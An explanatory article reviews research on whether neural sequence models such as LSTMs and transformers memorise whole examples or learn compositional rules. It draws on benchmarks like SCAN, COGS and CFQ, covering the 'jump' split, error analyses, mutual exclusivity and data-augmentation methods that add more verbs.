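# Structure and content in neural sequence models: memorising whole examples versus learning compositional rules

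## What structure and content mean, and two ways to fit the same examples

A sequence model is a neural network that reads a sequence of symbols and either continues it or produces another sequence. Machine translation systems and the large language models behind chatbots are sequence models. Developers show the network examples and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match. They do not write rules of grammar into it. A network whose outputs match may have linked each complete input to its complete output, as a phrase book does, or it may have learned patterns that still work when other words are substituted. Both can give perfect answers on the examples, but they give different answers on some inputs that the examples left out. Researchers have built small artificial languages to test which of the two networks learn.

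Most of the experiments use one of two network designs. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads one symbol at a time and carries forward a fixed-size list of numbers. Learned "gates" control how much of the old list it keeps at each step. A transformer processes all the input positions together. At each position, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from the other positions, weighting some more than others. For translation-like tasks, either design usually has an encoder that turns the input into numbers and a decoder that writes the output one symbol at a time.

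At each step the decoder gives a probability to every possible next symbol, and training raises the probability of the correct one. For an input x with the correct output y₁ … yₙ, training reduces the loss

−log p(y | x) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

This sum doesn't depend on how the network computes its probabilities. If every correct symbol gets a probability near 1, the loss is near zero, whether the network memorised the answer or derived it from rules.

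Researchers therefore distinguish several scores. Training accuracy is the share of training inputs that the trained network answers correctly, usually with every output symbol right. Ordinary test accuracy is the same share on new inputs drawn at random from the same pool. Out-of-distribution accuracy is the share on inputs chosen to differ from the training examples in a particular way. These inputs may be longer, or they may contain a held-out combination, whose parts all occur in training but never together in that way.

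### Commands and actions in SCAN

Lake and Baroni (2018) introduced SCAN, the standard small language for this work, in *Generalization without Systematicity*. It pairs commands in simplified English with sequences of actions. For example, "walk around left" becomes LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK, which means turn left and walk, repeated four times.

The language has 13 input words and 6 actions. Four verbs ("walk", "look", "run", "jump") can stand alone or take a direction, while "turn" always needs one. The direction is "left" or "right", with or without "opposite" or "around" in front of it. That makes 34 phrases. Each phrase can appear alone or with "twice" or "thrice", which gives 102 clauses. A command is one clause, or two clauses joined by "and" or "after", so there are 102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910 commands, each with exactly one correct output.

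Jiang, Zhou and Bansal write the language as a few functions in *Mutual Exclusivity Training and Primitive Augmentation to Induce Compositionality* (2022). In the table below, x is an action or a sequence of actions, d is a turn, and "+" means "followed by".

| Command | Function | Output |
|---|---|---|
| walk left | Rev(x, d) = d + x | LTURN WALK |
| walk opposite left | Oppo(x, d) = d + d + x | LTURN LTURN WALK |
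| walk around left | Around(x, d) = (d + x) × 4 | LTURN WALK, four times |
| walk twice | Twice(x) = x × 2 | WALK WALK |
| walk thrice | Thrice(x) = x × 3 | WALK WALK WALK |
| walk left and run | And(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ | LTURN WALK RUN |
| walk left after run | After(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + x₁ | RUN LTURN WALK |

The functions nest, so "jump around left twice" is Twice(Around(jump, left)), which produces sixteen actions. "Turn" fits the scheme if it contributes no action of its own, so that "turn around left" is four left turns.

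Structure is the pattern of an input or output with its replaceable words left blank, such as "x twice" for an input and "X X" for its output. Content is whatever fills the blanks, such as "walk" or "jump". A content word with its own fixed output, like "jump" with JUMP, is a primitive. The division between structure and content depends partly on which words one chooses to leave blank. *Rearranging the Familiar* (Loula, Baroni and Lake, 2018) lists twelve SCAN templates in which only the verb is blank, so "x around left" and "x around right" are separate structures. In the functions above, the direction is blank too, so both phrases have the same structure.

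A compositional rule is a learned mapping that applies the same structure to any suitable content, including content the model has not yet seen in that structure. Whole-example memorisation instead links each complete input to its complete output without separating the parts. This form of the contrast comes from Jiang and colleagues, who partly attribute the failures of standard models to a "tendency to memorize whole examples rather than separating structures from contents".

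### Two learners and one new command

Suppose the training set contains every SCAN command without the word "jump", plus the command "jump" by itself. Under the SCAN grammar, that makes 13,204 pairs.

The first imaginary learner is a table with 13,204 rows, each holding a command and its actions. The second has the seven functions above and a word list with seven entries (four verbs with their actions, two directions with their turns, and "turn", which has no action of its own). Both answer every training command correctly, so their training accuracy and loss are the same.

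Both learners are now given "jump twice". The second looks up "jump", finds JUMP, puts it into Twice and outputs JUMP JUMP. Lake and Baroni write the rule as translate(x twice) = translate(x) translate(x), so once the learner knows translate(jump), it needs to learn nothing more to translate "jump twice".

The table has no row for "jump twice", but a real network always outputs something, so the fair comparison is with a table that falls back on a similar row. If that row is "walk twice", the output is WALK WALK, which has the right structure but the wrong content. This is a primitive error. If the row is "jump", the output is a single JUMP, which is a structural error. Jiang and colleagues report primitive errors in a transformer that sometimes answered "jump left twice" with the actions for "walk left twice".

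The second learner also memorises. It has to store the link between "jump" and JUMP, because nothing about the word itself determines that output. The two learners differ in the size of the pieces they store and in whether they can reuse them.

There are other ways to fit the same data. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions*, point out that a network could learn that no command of more than one word ever produces a JUMP. This rule is general and true of every training pair, but wrong on every test command. The evidence for the right rule is also incomplete, because "twice" appears with "walk", "run" and "look", but nothing in the training set shows that "jump" is the same sort of word. Lake and Baroni concede that this may be too opaque for a computational model, although they suspect that people would manage it. So a wrong answer to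 "jump twice" does not by itself show that a network stores whole examples, since it may have learned the structure but failed to apply it to the new word.

Standard networks can at least represent a compositional solution. In *Memorize or generalize?*, Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018) created eight arbitrary tables, each matching every three-bit string to another, and had networks apply two in a row. A network has to memorise the tables, but it can learn a general rule for chaining them. When the researchers directly trained an LSTM's internal state to follow the chaining procedure, it answered 96% of all the single and chained problems correctly, without having seen any chained ones. Ordinary training on input–output pairs rarely led to such a solution.

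The underlying worry predates LSTMs. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that human language ability is systematic, in that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". A person who had learned English from an enormous phrase book could easily know one and not the other, since "you can learn any part of a phrase book without learning the rest". They concluded that thought must use representations built from reusable parts, and that the neural networks then proposed as models of the mind lacked them, though a network could still serve as the hardware for a symbol-processing machine. They thought the phrase book account was about right for vocabulary, and the second learner's word list is a phrase book in this sense.

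### Recitation and overfitting

In most writing on large language models, "memorisation" has a different meaning: a model reproducing passages of its training text. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collects the definitions. Under one of the most common, a model has memorised a passage if, given the opening, it continues the passage word for word. That test can't distinguish the rule learner from the table on SCAN, because each command has only one correct output and both reproduce the training outputs exactly. What the paper calls counterfactual memorisation is closer to the meaning here. It compares a model trained on a given example with one trained without it. If "walk thrice" is removed from the training set, the rule learner still answers it correctly, but the table no longer has a row for it.

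Whole-example memorisation also differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones from the same pool. A table of complete commands would overfit in this way, because every command in a random test set is new. But suppose a learner stores a table of 102 clauses, with "walk twice" and "run twice" as unrelated entries, plus the two rules for "and" and "after". Each clause occurs in 407 of the 20,910 commands, so a random 80% of the commands will almost certainly include every clause many times. This learner scores 100% on the random test without having learned what "twice" means. Jiang and colleagues describe this kind of case as a model treating a function like an idiom, a special phrase to memorise on its own.

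Lake and Baroni found that even when they trained on only 2% of the commands, every clause in the random test set also occurred in training, eight times on average. Such a test requires little of a model, so a high score could come from rules, from a table of clauses, or from what Baroni (2019), in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks*, calls "fuzzy, similarity-based" generalisation.

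### The test sets

To separate these possibilities, researchers choose which commands to hold back. The main divisions of SCAN, or splits, are these:

| Split | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% of commands, chosen at random | The other 20% |
| Length | The 16,990 commands needing up to 22 actions | The 3,920 needing 24 to 48 |
| Jump | "Jump" alone, and all commands without it | The 7,706 longer commands with "jump" |
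| Around-right | Commands with "around" and with "right", but no verb with "around right" | Commands with "x around right", such as "walk around right" |
| Maximum compound divergence | About 8,000 commands | About 1,000 commands whose parts are familiar and whose combinations mostly are not |

Lake and Baroni introduced the random, length and jump splits. In the jump split, they repeated the command "jump" on its own until it made up about a tenth of all training presentations, so that too little exposure to the word could not explain a failure. Networks that score almost perfectly on the random split can score close to zero on the jump split.

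Loula and colleagues added the around-right split to remove the difficulty of a rare new word. The network has seen "around" and "right" often in training, including in "around left" and "opposite right". To handle "around right", it needs to learn that "left" and "right" work the same way.

The last split in the table comes from *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019). They wanted a measure that did not depend on someone choosing a word to hold back. They call the elementary rules that generate an example its atoms, and the ways those rules combine its compounds. Training on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and then testing on "Who produced Inception?" keeps the atoms the same but changes the compounds. Compound divergence measures how much the mix of compounds in the test set differs from the mix in training,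 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common).

For training frequencies p and test frequencies q, the divergence is 1 − Σ pᵅq¹⁻ᵅ, summed over all atoms or all compounds. For atoms, α is 0.5, which treats the two sets alike. For compounds, α is 0.1, so whether a compound appears in training matters much more than how often. A compound that makes up 1% of training adds about 0.63 × q⁰·⁹ to the sum, since 0.01⁰·¹ ≈ 0.63, while one absent from training adds zero. A search procedure adds examples to the training or test set, keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02 and making compound divergence as high as it can. On SCAN, compound divergence reaches about 0.74, compared with 0.44 for a length split and 0.05 for a random split.

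Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) note in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* that the measure uses only the inputs or only the outputs, never the mapping between them. It shows that the test combinations are unusual, but the designers have to ensure separately that a compositional rule would produce the right answers.

Keysers and colleagues also built a larger dataset for the purpose, CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions). It has 239,357 English questions, mostly about films and the people who make them, each paired with a query in the database language SPARQL. Generating it takes 443 rules, compared with 38 for SCAN. The networks they tried correctly answered more than 95% of the questions in a random test set, but fewer than 20% in the high-divergence splits.

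The third dataset, *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020), is closer to linguistics. It pairs generated English sentences with logical forms, which represent who did what to whom. "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes a formula containing a hedgehog, a particular cake and an eating event, with the hedgehog as agent and the cake as the thing eaten. The dataset has 24,155 training examples, an ordinary test set of 3,000, and a generalisation set with 1,000 examples for each of 21 kinds of gap in the training data. Kim and Linzen's models scored 96–99% on the ordinary test set and 16–35% on the generalisation set.

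Eighteen of the 21 gaps require lexical generalisation, which means applying a known structure to a word not seen in it before. For example, "hedgehog" might appear only as a subject in training and then as an object in the test. The other three require structural generalisation, which means handling a new or more deeply nested structure built from known parts. In one, phrases like "the cake on the plate" are always objects in training and become subjects in the test. In the other two, phrases or clauses are nested up to twelve deep in the test, after a depth of at most two in training.

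COGS scores need careful interpretation because they also depend on how the logical forms are written. *ReCOGS* (Wu et al., 2023) found that three incidental details of the notation had a large effect on performance.

Researchers also disagree about whether the structural cases are a fair test. Moisio and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal by Geiger and others, who judge fairness using an imaginary learner somewhere between the two above. This learner is a recursive lookup table that stores each function with every kind of argument the function takes in the training set. A test is fair if the training set provides all the entries the table needs. By this standard, it is fair to test "hedgehog" as an object, since other simple nouns have already filled that role, but unfair to test "the cake on the plate" as a subject or to include the other two structural cases. Moisio and colleagues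 think this standard is too strict. They attribute the poor structural scores to training sets that contain many different words but very few ways of building a phrase.

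## What models get wrong when a known word appears in new combinations

Lake and Baroni ran the first jump experiment on recurrent networks, the family that includes the LSTM. They built 180 versions that differed in design (one type was the GRU, a gated network similar to the LSTM), size, whether they used attention, and how much of the network was randomly switched off during training. They trained each version five times from different starting weights, with 100,000 presentations of training commands per run.

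The table gives the sizes of three splits, as Li and colleagues list them, and two of Lake and Baroni's scores for each. One is the best score any version reached on that split, and the other is from the LSTM that performed best overall.

| Split | Training entries | Test commands | Best version | Best LSTM overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 16,728 | 4,182 | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| "Turn left" | 21,890 | 1,208 | 90.3% | 90.0% |
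| Jump | 14,670 | 7,706 | 1.2% | 0.08% |

The jump training set contains 13,204 distinct commands, one of which, "jump", appears 1,467 times. In a typical run, the LSTM got only two of the 7,706 test commands right: "jump and run opposite right" and "jump and walk around left thrice". Both answers begin with a single JUMP, as does the answer to "jump" alone.

The "turn left" split has the same design. The network sees "turn left" only as a complete command in training, and the test puts it into longer ones. Lake and Baroni attribute the much higher score on this split to the training outputs. In the "jump" split, JUMP occurs only as the answer to "jump". Here, LTURN occurs in the answers to thousands of training commands, such as "walk left and jump left", so the network has plenty of evidence about where it goes in a sequence.

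The "turn left" test is also narrower, because the SCAN grammar allows "turn left" in only three clauses (alone, with "twice" and with "thrice") but allows "jump" in 21, including those with "around" and "opposite".

A network can also score high on "turn left" without learning a general rule. In the typical run, all 45 errors were on commands that joined another clause to "turn left" or "turn left thrice". The LSTM answered "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but not "jump right and turn left". In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) found that scores on this split ranged from 53% to 92% depending on the network. Their GRU with attention improved from 59% to 91% when they stopped it from using its previous output word. They argue that a network can do well on this split by translating the command piece by piece.

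### The errors of one transformer

Jiang and colleagues examined a transformer's wrong outputs on the jump split, where it averaged 3.49% over five runs. Their procedure favoured the model, because they used a tenth of the test commands to choose the best saved version from each run.

In 79.8% of test cases, the model repeated an output from the training set instead of producing JUMP. In more than 63%, it also got the structure wrong.

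In the primitive error already mentioned, the transformer sometimes answered "jump left twice" with LTURN WALK LTURN WALK instead of LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP.

The model made a structural error on the command "jump around left and run thrice". The answer should end with RUN RUN RUN, but the model gave the structure for "jump around left and run", which ends with a single RUN. "Run thrice" occurs in hundreds of training commands, so the presence of "jump" seems to have disrupted the model's handling of a phrase it otherwise knew.

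Primitive errors made up 23% of cases on average and structural errors 74%. Jiang and colleagues describe the 23% as a share of the errors, but the two rates and the accuracy add up to about 100%, so they are evidently shares of all test commands. Both error rates vary widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 20 and 21 percentage points, so one run could have almost no primitive errors and another more than 40%. This variation may be why the paper gives both "more than 63%" and 74% for wrong structures.

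The 79.8% figure instead counts answers that repeat a training output. A primitive error like the one above always does, because "walk left twice" is a training command. So if the figures describe the same runs, the 79.8% is made up of roughly 23 points of primitive errors and 57 points of structural errors. In these structural errors, the model gave the correct answer to a training command with a different structure. For the remaining test commands, about 17%, the model produced a wrong structure that either contained a JUMP or matched no training output.

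### Whether the errors show memorisation

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the transformer has not separately learned that "x left twice" gives LTURN X LTURN X and that "walk" gives WALK. The transformer's errors are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they first appear.

A lookup table's answers to the test commands depend on how it handles commands it has not stored. *What they do when in doubt* (2020) defines one version of memorisation on this split, in which the learner answers every command containing "jump" with a single JUMP. Jiang and colleagues' transformer did not do this, since about 80% of its answers contained no JUMP.

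The transformer was also not acting as a table that falls back on the training command with the most words in common with the test command. Such a table would always get the structure right and make only primitive errors, because every test command differs from some training command only in having "jump" in place of another verb. The transformer got the structure wrong in about three quarters of cases. This does not rule out a table that measures similarity in some other way.

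A transformer that put "jump" in the right slot but output the wrong action would give the same answers as the fallback table, so the primitive errors alone can't distinguish the two.

Tests with familiar verbs give better evidence that models separate verbs from the structures around them. Loula and colleagues removed every command containing "jump around right" from training, but left in "jump" with other structures and "around right" with other verbs. The same kind of LSTM that had failed on the jump split answered 98.4% of the held-out commands correctly. It could hardly have done so if it stored each verb phrase as a separate item. Yet it scored only 2.5% when no verb had appeared with "around right" in training. The LSTM had therefore learned to use "around right" as a unit with different verbs, without learning how "around" and "right" combine.

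Other networks fall in between. Dessì and Baroni (2019), in *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs*, tested a convolutional network, which processes short windows of neighbouring words. It averaged 69.2% on the jump split, and its errors were spread fairly evenly. If it had learned some rules and missed others, the errors should have clustered around particular words, such as "thrice". The network answered "jump left after walk" correctly but left out the jump in "jump left after run". Dessì and Baroni conclude that a network can generalise a good deal without anything like rules. That makes it hard to infer either memorisation or rule learning from a test score.

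### A new word or a new output

Loula and colleagues argue that the jump failure comes mostly from the difficulty of learning a new word. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which it adjusts during training. If the embedding of "jump" ends up far from those of the other verbs, the network can fail to treat it as a verb, even if it has learned good rules for verbs.

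Lake and Baroni's measurements fit this explanation. They compared the LSTM's internal states after reading different commands, using cosine similarity, where 1 means two states point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. "Run" was close to "look" (0.73) and "walk" (0.65). The closest command to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. Repeating "jump" in training didn't prevent this, because the network could learn to answer it with JUMP without forming a state similar to those for the other verbs.

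It also matters whether the output is familiar. Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, changed the meaning of "jump" to WALK throughout the training and test sets. In training, "jump" still appeared only by itself, but WALK now also appeared in the outputs for thousands of other commands. A transformer scored almost 100% on the test set.

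This version of the test is easier because a network that confuses "jump" with "walk" now gets full marks. That can't fully explain the improvement, because Jiang and colleagues' transformer would have failed this test too if it had kept making structural errors in three quarters of cases. A likely reason is that training "jump" and "walk" towards the same output also makes their embeddings more similar, so that every rule for "walk" works for "jump". The experiment therefore shows that the rarity of the input word isn't enough to cause the failure, but it doesn't refute the embedding explanation. It suggests that a familiar output is one way of getting a good embedding.

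It also helps to show the model JUMP in a longer output during training. When Bastings and colleagues added one longer "jump" command to the training set, the accuracy of their GRU with attention rose from 12.5% to about 58%.

The embedding explanation doesn't account for the LSTM's 2.5% on "around right", where the model had practised every word extensively. For some transformers, though, the new word seems to be the main obstacle. The standard transformer in *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?* (Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov, 2021) scored 97.6% on the around-right split but 3.4% on jump. Jiang and colleagues' transformer scored only about 20% on around-right, so this contrast depends on how the model is set up.

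### Mutual exclusivity

Children have a helpful expectation, called mutual exclusivity, that a new word does not mean something that already has a word. In a 1988 study by Ellen Markman and Gwyn Wachtel, an experimenter showed children a familiar object, such as a cup, and an unfamiliar one, and asked for the "dax". The children tended to choose the unfamiliar object. Mutual exclusivity is only a preference, and children have to override it to learn that a Dalmatian is also a dog.

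In SCAN, a learner with the same expectation would be less likely to answer "jump twice" with WALK WALK, because that is already the answer to "walk twice". The expectation holds for every command in the jump test, since each correct answer contains JUMP and differs from every output in training, though it doesn't hold for all of SCAN, where "walk and walk" also gives WALK WALK. Every repeated output that Jiang and colleagues counted was therefore a mistake that mutual exclusivity would have prevented, and they went on to design a training method around it.

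Gandhi and Lake (2019), in *Mutual exclusivity as a challenge for deep neural networks*, tested whether networks have this expectation or acquire it. They paired 100 made-up words with 100 objects at random, one object per word, trained networks on 90 of the pairs, and then presented each of the ten remaining words. No learner could know the correct object, but one that had learned the one-to-one pattern would choose among the ten unused objects. Gandhi and Lake scored each network by the total probability it gave to those ten. A perfect learner would score 1, and a network that spread its probability evenly across all 100 objects would score 0.1.

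They tried more than 400 models, with different sizes, training procedures and penalties on the weights. None scored close to 1. In almost all the models, the score fell during training, and most or all of the probability ended up on familiar objects. The exception was a model penalised for overconfident predictions. Its score stayed at the untrained level, and its predictions for familiar words became less confident. Providing thousands of one-to-one examples didn't help.

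The same thing happened with sequences. Gandhi and Lake trained GRU encoder–decoders, with and without attention, to translate strings of one to five words symbol by symbol. At test time, ten words were familiar and ten were new. The networks learned the training set perfectly, but the probability they gave to unused outputs fell to zero within a few training steps.

Gandhi and Lake trace this to the training objective, which rewards the network for giving a high probability to the correct output. Probabilities must add up to 1, so anything given to an output that is never correct is wasted. In the usual final layer, each output k has a score zₖ, and its probability is

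pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

If y is the correct output, the loss is −log p_y, and its slope with respect to the score zₖ of any other output k is pₖ, the probability the model assigns to k. This slope is always positive, so the training step lowers zₖ. Every training example therefore lowers the score of an output that never occurs in training.

JUMP differs slightly because it does occur in training, but it is the correct output only when the command is "jump". The objective therefore teaches the network to produce JUMP after that one-word command and suppress it everywhere else, which is the false rule that Li and colleagues warned about. Training does not restrict LTURN to a single command in this way in the "turn left" split, nor does it restrict WALK in Patel and colleagues' version of the test.

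Whether networks should have the bias depends on the task. In three translation datasets, Gandhi and Lake found that for thousands of sentences, a new word in the source was a good sign of a new word in the translation, so a learner going through the data once would benefit from expecting one. Networks can make this inference when researchers train them specifically to do so, but ordinary training didn't produce it, even when the data followed the pattern without exception.

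### The effect of model settings

A low score may also reflect a poorly configured network. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, raised a transformer's score on the COGS generalisation set from 35% to 81% without adding any new mechanism. Much of the gain came from longer training. The original researchers had used early stopping, which ends training once the score on ordinary validation examples stops improving, and turning it off in their code was enough to reach 65%. The rest came from changing how the network scales its embeddings and adjusting a few other training settings.

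The original setup was also fragile. Changing the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights, from 1 to 2 reduced the score to 2.5%. The different versions all scored 100% on the ordinary validation set, so it revealed none of these differences. The loss on the generalisation set was also misleading. It rose during training even as accuracy improved, because the model's wrong answers got worse faster than its right answers improved.

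On SCAN, Csordás and colleagues tested only the split by length, so their results don't show that better settings would fix the jump problem. Jiang and colleagues based their transformer on these recommendations and still got 3.49%. In *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks* (2021), Ontañón, Ainslie and colleagues tried seven ways of representing word positions, a mechanism for copying input words, and six model sizes. Several of these choices made a large difference on other tasks, but the jump score never exceeded 1.1%. In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026), a two-layer transformer scored zero under all four schedules tried for weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small.

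Chaabouni and colleagues had more success with two small changes to attention: a learned number in each layer that controls how much attention contributes, and a learned adjustment for the distance between two words. Together these raised the jump score from 3.4% to 43.0%, while the score on the random split stayed at 100%. The 43.0% is the average for whichever settings did best on the test, so it shows roughly what the design can achieve, and a user should expect a lower score.

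| Network trained only on SCAN | Source | Jump accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | Lake and Baroni | 1.2% |
| GRU with attention | Bastings and colleagues | 12.5% |
| Convolutional network | Dessì and Baroni | 69.2% |
| Transformer, various designs | Ontañón and colleagues | 0–1.1% |
| Transformer | Jiang and colleagues | 3.5% |
| Transformer | Chaabouni and colleagues | 3.4% |
| Transformer with modified attention | Chaabouni and colleagues | 43.0% |

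All of these networks are small and started from random weights. Jiang and colleagues list a score of 98.3% for T5-11B, a far larger transformer pretrained on ordinary text. Size and pretraining are not essential, however, since Patel and colleagues got near-perfect scores from small standard transformers by adding more verbs to the training set.

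## How the variety and repetition of training examples decide what is learned

In SCAN's jump training set, "around left" occurs with only four words: "walk", "run", "look" and "turn". A network can fit so few cases by storing each one separately. Adding verbs increases the amount it would have to store this way and gives it more evidence that verbs are interchangeable. Researchers have tested both effects by changing the training examples while keeping the type of network the same.

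### The cost of storing every combination

Suppose v verbs each appear in t templates, where a template is a command with the verb left blank. A table of complete commands needs v × t entries, one for each combination. A factored solution, which stores verbs and templates separately, needs only about v + t.

| Verbs | Templates | Entries in the table | Entries in the factored solution |
|---|---|---|---|
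| 4 | 30 | 120 | 34 |
| 100 | 30 | 3,000 | 130 |

Each new verb adds 30 entries to the table but only one to the factored solution. Zhou, Jiang and Bansal (2023) similarly propose in *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization* that memorising gets harder as the number and complexity of distinct examples grow, while the rules stay about as hard to learn, so training should increasingly favour the rules.

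This argument is an intuition, not a proof. It assumes that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce the loss, finds a solution with fewer parts more easily, which only experiments can confirm. The loss measures wrong predictions and doesn't depend on how many entries the network stores, and a network with a million weights may have plenty of room for 3,000 short entries.

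Even a network that has learned the factored solution needs evidence that "jump" is a verb. Jiang and colleagues therefore propose two conditions that the training data must meet before a network can apply a function to a new word. One is that the function must occur with enough different words, because otherwise the network can memorise each phrase whole.

The other condition is that the new word must share enough contexts with the words the function already takes. It can do this by appearing in many of the same functions as one of them, as "right" does with "left" (as in "walk left" and "walk right"), or by sharing a single function with many of them. "Jump" occurs only as a one-word command, so the only sign that it is a verb is that "walk", "run" and "look" are also one-word commands. Jiang and colleagues don't say how many words or contexts are enough, so their conditions can't be used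 to predict a score.

### Inventing new verbs

To test these conditions, Jiang and colleagues wrote a procedure called prim2primX, which adds invented words to the training set. One training pair, for example, is "walk left twice" → LTURN WALK LTURN WALK.

1. The program searches the training set for input words that always go with a particular output symbol. WALK appears in an output exactly when "walk" appears in the input, so the two form a pair. "Twice" has no such partner, because it only affects how the actions are arranged.
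2. The program adds the same suffix to both members of the pair, which gives "walk0 left twice" → LTURN WALK0 LTURN WALK0.
3. It adds the new example to the training set and keeps the original.

Jiang and colleagues added 15 invented words, such as "walk0", five for each original word. The network gives every word its own embedding, so at the start of training "walk0" is no more similar to "walk" than any other word is. Their procedure never puts "jump" into a longer command.

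| Network | Jump, original data | Jump, with prim2primX | Around-right, original data | Around-right, with prim2primX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 3.49% | 63.65% | 19.86% | 84.50% |
| LSTM | 0.58% | 3.34% | 10.33% | 97.67% |

The transformer almost stopped making primitive errors, which fell from 23% of test commands to 0.5%. Structural errors fell from 74% to 36%.

The LSTM's two scores fit the condition about shared contexts. "Left" and "right" share many contexts in training, but "jump" shares only one with the other verbs, and 15 invented words may be too few to make up for that. However, part of the LSTM's improvement may come from longer training, because Jiang and colleagues trained it for 40,000 steps on the larger dataset and only 8,000 on the original.

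More invented words did not always help. With one to five new versions of each original word, the transformer's validation scores on jump were 22%, 77%, 78%, 56% and 63%. The standard deviations between runs were 8 to 17 percentage points, so the drop after three may be partly due to chance. Zhou and colleagues used the same method with 20 new versions of each word, and a transformer averaged 99.68% on jump, with a standard deviation of 0.32 points. With 200 versions, it averaged 99.93%.

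### Recombining existing words

An earlier method adds new sentences without adding new words. *Good-Enough Compositional Data Augmentation* (Andreas, 2019) introduced GECA, which treats two fragments as interchangeable if they occur in at least one identical context. A fragment can have gaps and can include parts of both the input and the output. For example, "walk" → WALK and "jump" → JUMP each occur as a whole example with nothing around them, so GECA treats them as interchangeable. It turns "walk left twice" into "jump left twice" and changes the output to match.

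Adding 395 such examples to the 12,620 original ones raised an LSTM's score on jump from 0 to 87%. On around-right, the method raised the score from 0 to 82%. Andreas points out that GECA's success on jump depends on three examples, the one-word commands "run", "walk" and "look". Without them, an ordinary network would fit the training set equally well, but GECA couldn't produce any new commands with "jump". GECA therefore infers that "jump" is a verb, and the network only has to learn from the examples it produces.

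The high scores are hard to interpret because GECA puts "jump" into longer training commands, which the split was designed to exclude. Andreas found that GECA generated 5% of the jump test commands outright. He also found that, of the pairs of words or actions that occur together in the test set, 96% also occur together in training with GECA, up from 83% without it. Patel and colleagues argue that a high score on this modified split is no longer evidence of compositional generalisation.

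Jiang and colleagues designed a control that separates learning a rule from having seen the test combinations. They added a new one-word command, "dax" → DAX, to training sets already augmented for the jump split. They then tested the network on commands such as "dax around left twice" without augmenting the data again. The augmentation methods included prim2primX, GECA and a method from *Learning to Recombine and Resample Data for Compositional Generalization* (2020) that uses a trained model to recombine examples.

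| Augmentation | Jump | Dax |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| GECA | 87% | 6.3% |
| Learned recombination | 88% | 7.9% |
| prim2primX | 63.7% | 65.4% |

The two GECA scores come from different networks, an LSTM for "jump" (reported by Andreas) and a transformer for "dax", but the difference between them is still large. If the recombined data had taught the network that any one-word command can fill the verb slot, it should have handled "dax" too. With prim2primX, "jump" and "dax" both occur only alone, and the network handles them about equally well.

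Memorisation doesn't fully explain GECA's result either. GECA generated only a twentieth of the test commands, so most of the 87% that the network got right were commands it had never seen. The network learned to use "jump" flexibly, much as the LSTM of Loula and colleagues used "around right" with different verbs, but it didn't learn how to handle another new verb.

Recombination is also difficult to apply outside simple languages. *Improving Compositional Generalization with Latent Structure and Data Augmentation* (2021) reports that GECA took too much computation to run on COGS. GECA made performance worse on a version of SCAN in which commands refer to objects in a small visual world. According to *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (2020), it added red squares as target objects without adding the matching words to the commands.

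### More verbs in a training set of the same size

Augmentation usually makes the training set larger, which could explain some of the improvement. Patel and colleagues avoided this by keeping the training set at about 13,200 commands. They invented verbs such as "swim" and "clap", removed some of the original commands to make room, and gave each verb an equal share. With 100 verbs, each had about 130 commands. "Jump" still occurred once, by itself, and the test set stayed the same. Accuracy rose with the number of verbs for both LSTMs and transformers, and the transformers reached nearly 100%.

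The simplest version of the storage argument can't explain this result, because a table of complete commands needs about 13,200 rows whether those commands use three verbs or 100. A table of clauses does grow with the number of verbs. Each ordinary verb can form 21 clauses in SCAN, so three verbs give 63 and 100 verbs give 2,100. But the extra verbs also provide more evidence that "jump" belongs with them, and this experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of a larger table.

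Patel and colleagues then varied the number of verbs and the number of commands per verb. The more verbs they included, the less data the transformer needed. It could do well with about 2,000 training commands, less than a fifth of the original number.

The result also held for several new verbs at once. When the researchers added ten verbs that appeared only on their own, including "jump", the best transformer answered 94.5% of 77,060 test commands correctly. In another variation, they replaced the command "jump" with one longer command, such as "jump twice". Accuracy was then near zero with the original verbs and nearly perfect with 100 verbs.

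The number of example words may also help explain why lexical generalisation looks easier on COGS than on SCAN. COGS tests three isolated words (a verb, a common noun and a proper noun), and its training set has 80 other verbs, 40 other common nouns and 20 other proper nouns. The SCAN jump split has three ordinary verbs besides "jump". When Patel and colleagues removed example words from COGS but kept the training set at 2,500 sentences, accuracy fell.

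### What changes in the network

Patel and colleagues found that as the number of verbs increased, the embedding of "jump" moved closer to those of the other verbs on all three distance measures they tried. Zhou and colleagues found something similar when they projected the embeddings onto their direction of greatest variation. With the original data, "jump" was at −0.84 and the other three verbs were between 0.02 and 0.75. After twentyfold augmentation, all four were between 0.41 and 0.75.

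This is consistent with the embedding explanation of the jump failure, but it doesn't show that distant embeddings cause the failure, since something else in training could cause both.

A two-stage experiment by Patel and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They first trained a transformer on 50 verbs with 200 commands each, then continued training it on the ordinary jump training set. The transformer did very poorly on the jump test when the second stage trained all the weights, but almost perfectly when the researchers froze the encoder and decoder and trained only the embeddings and the output layer.

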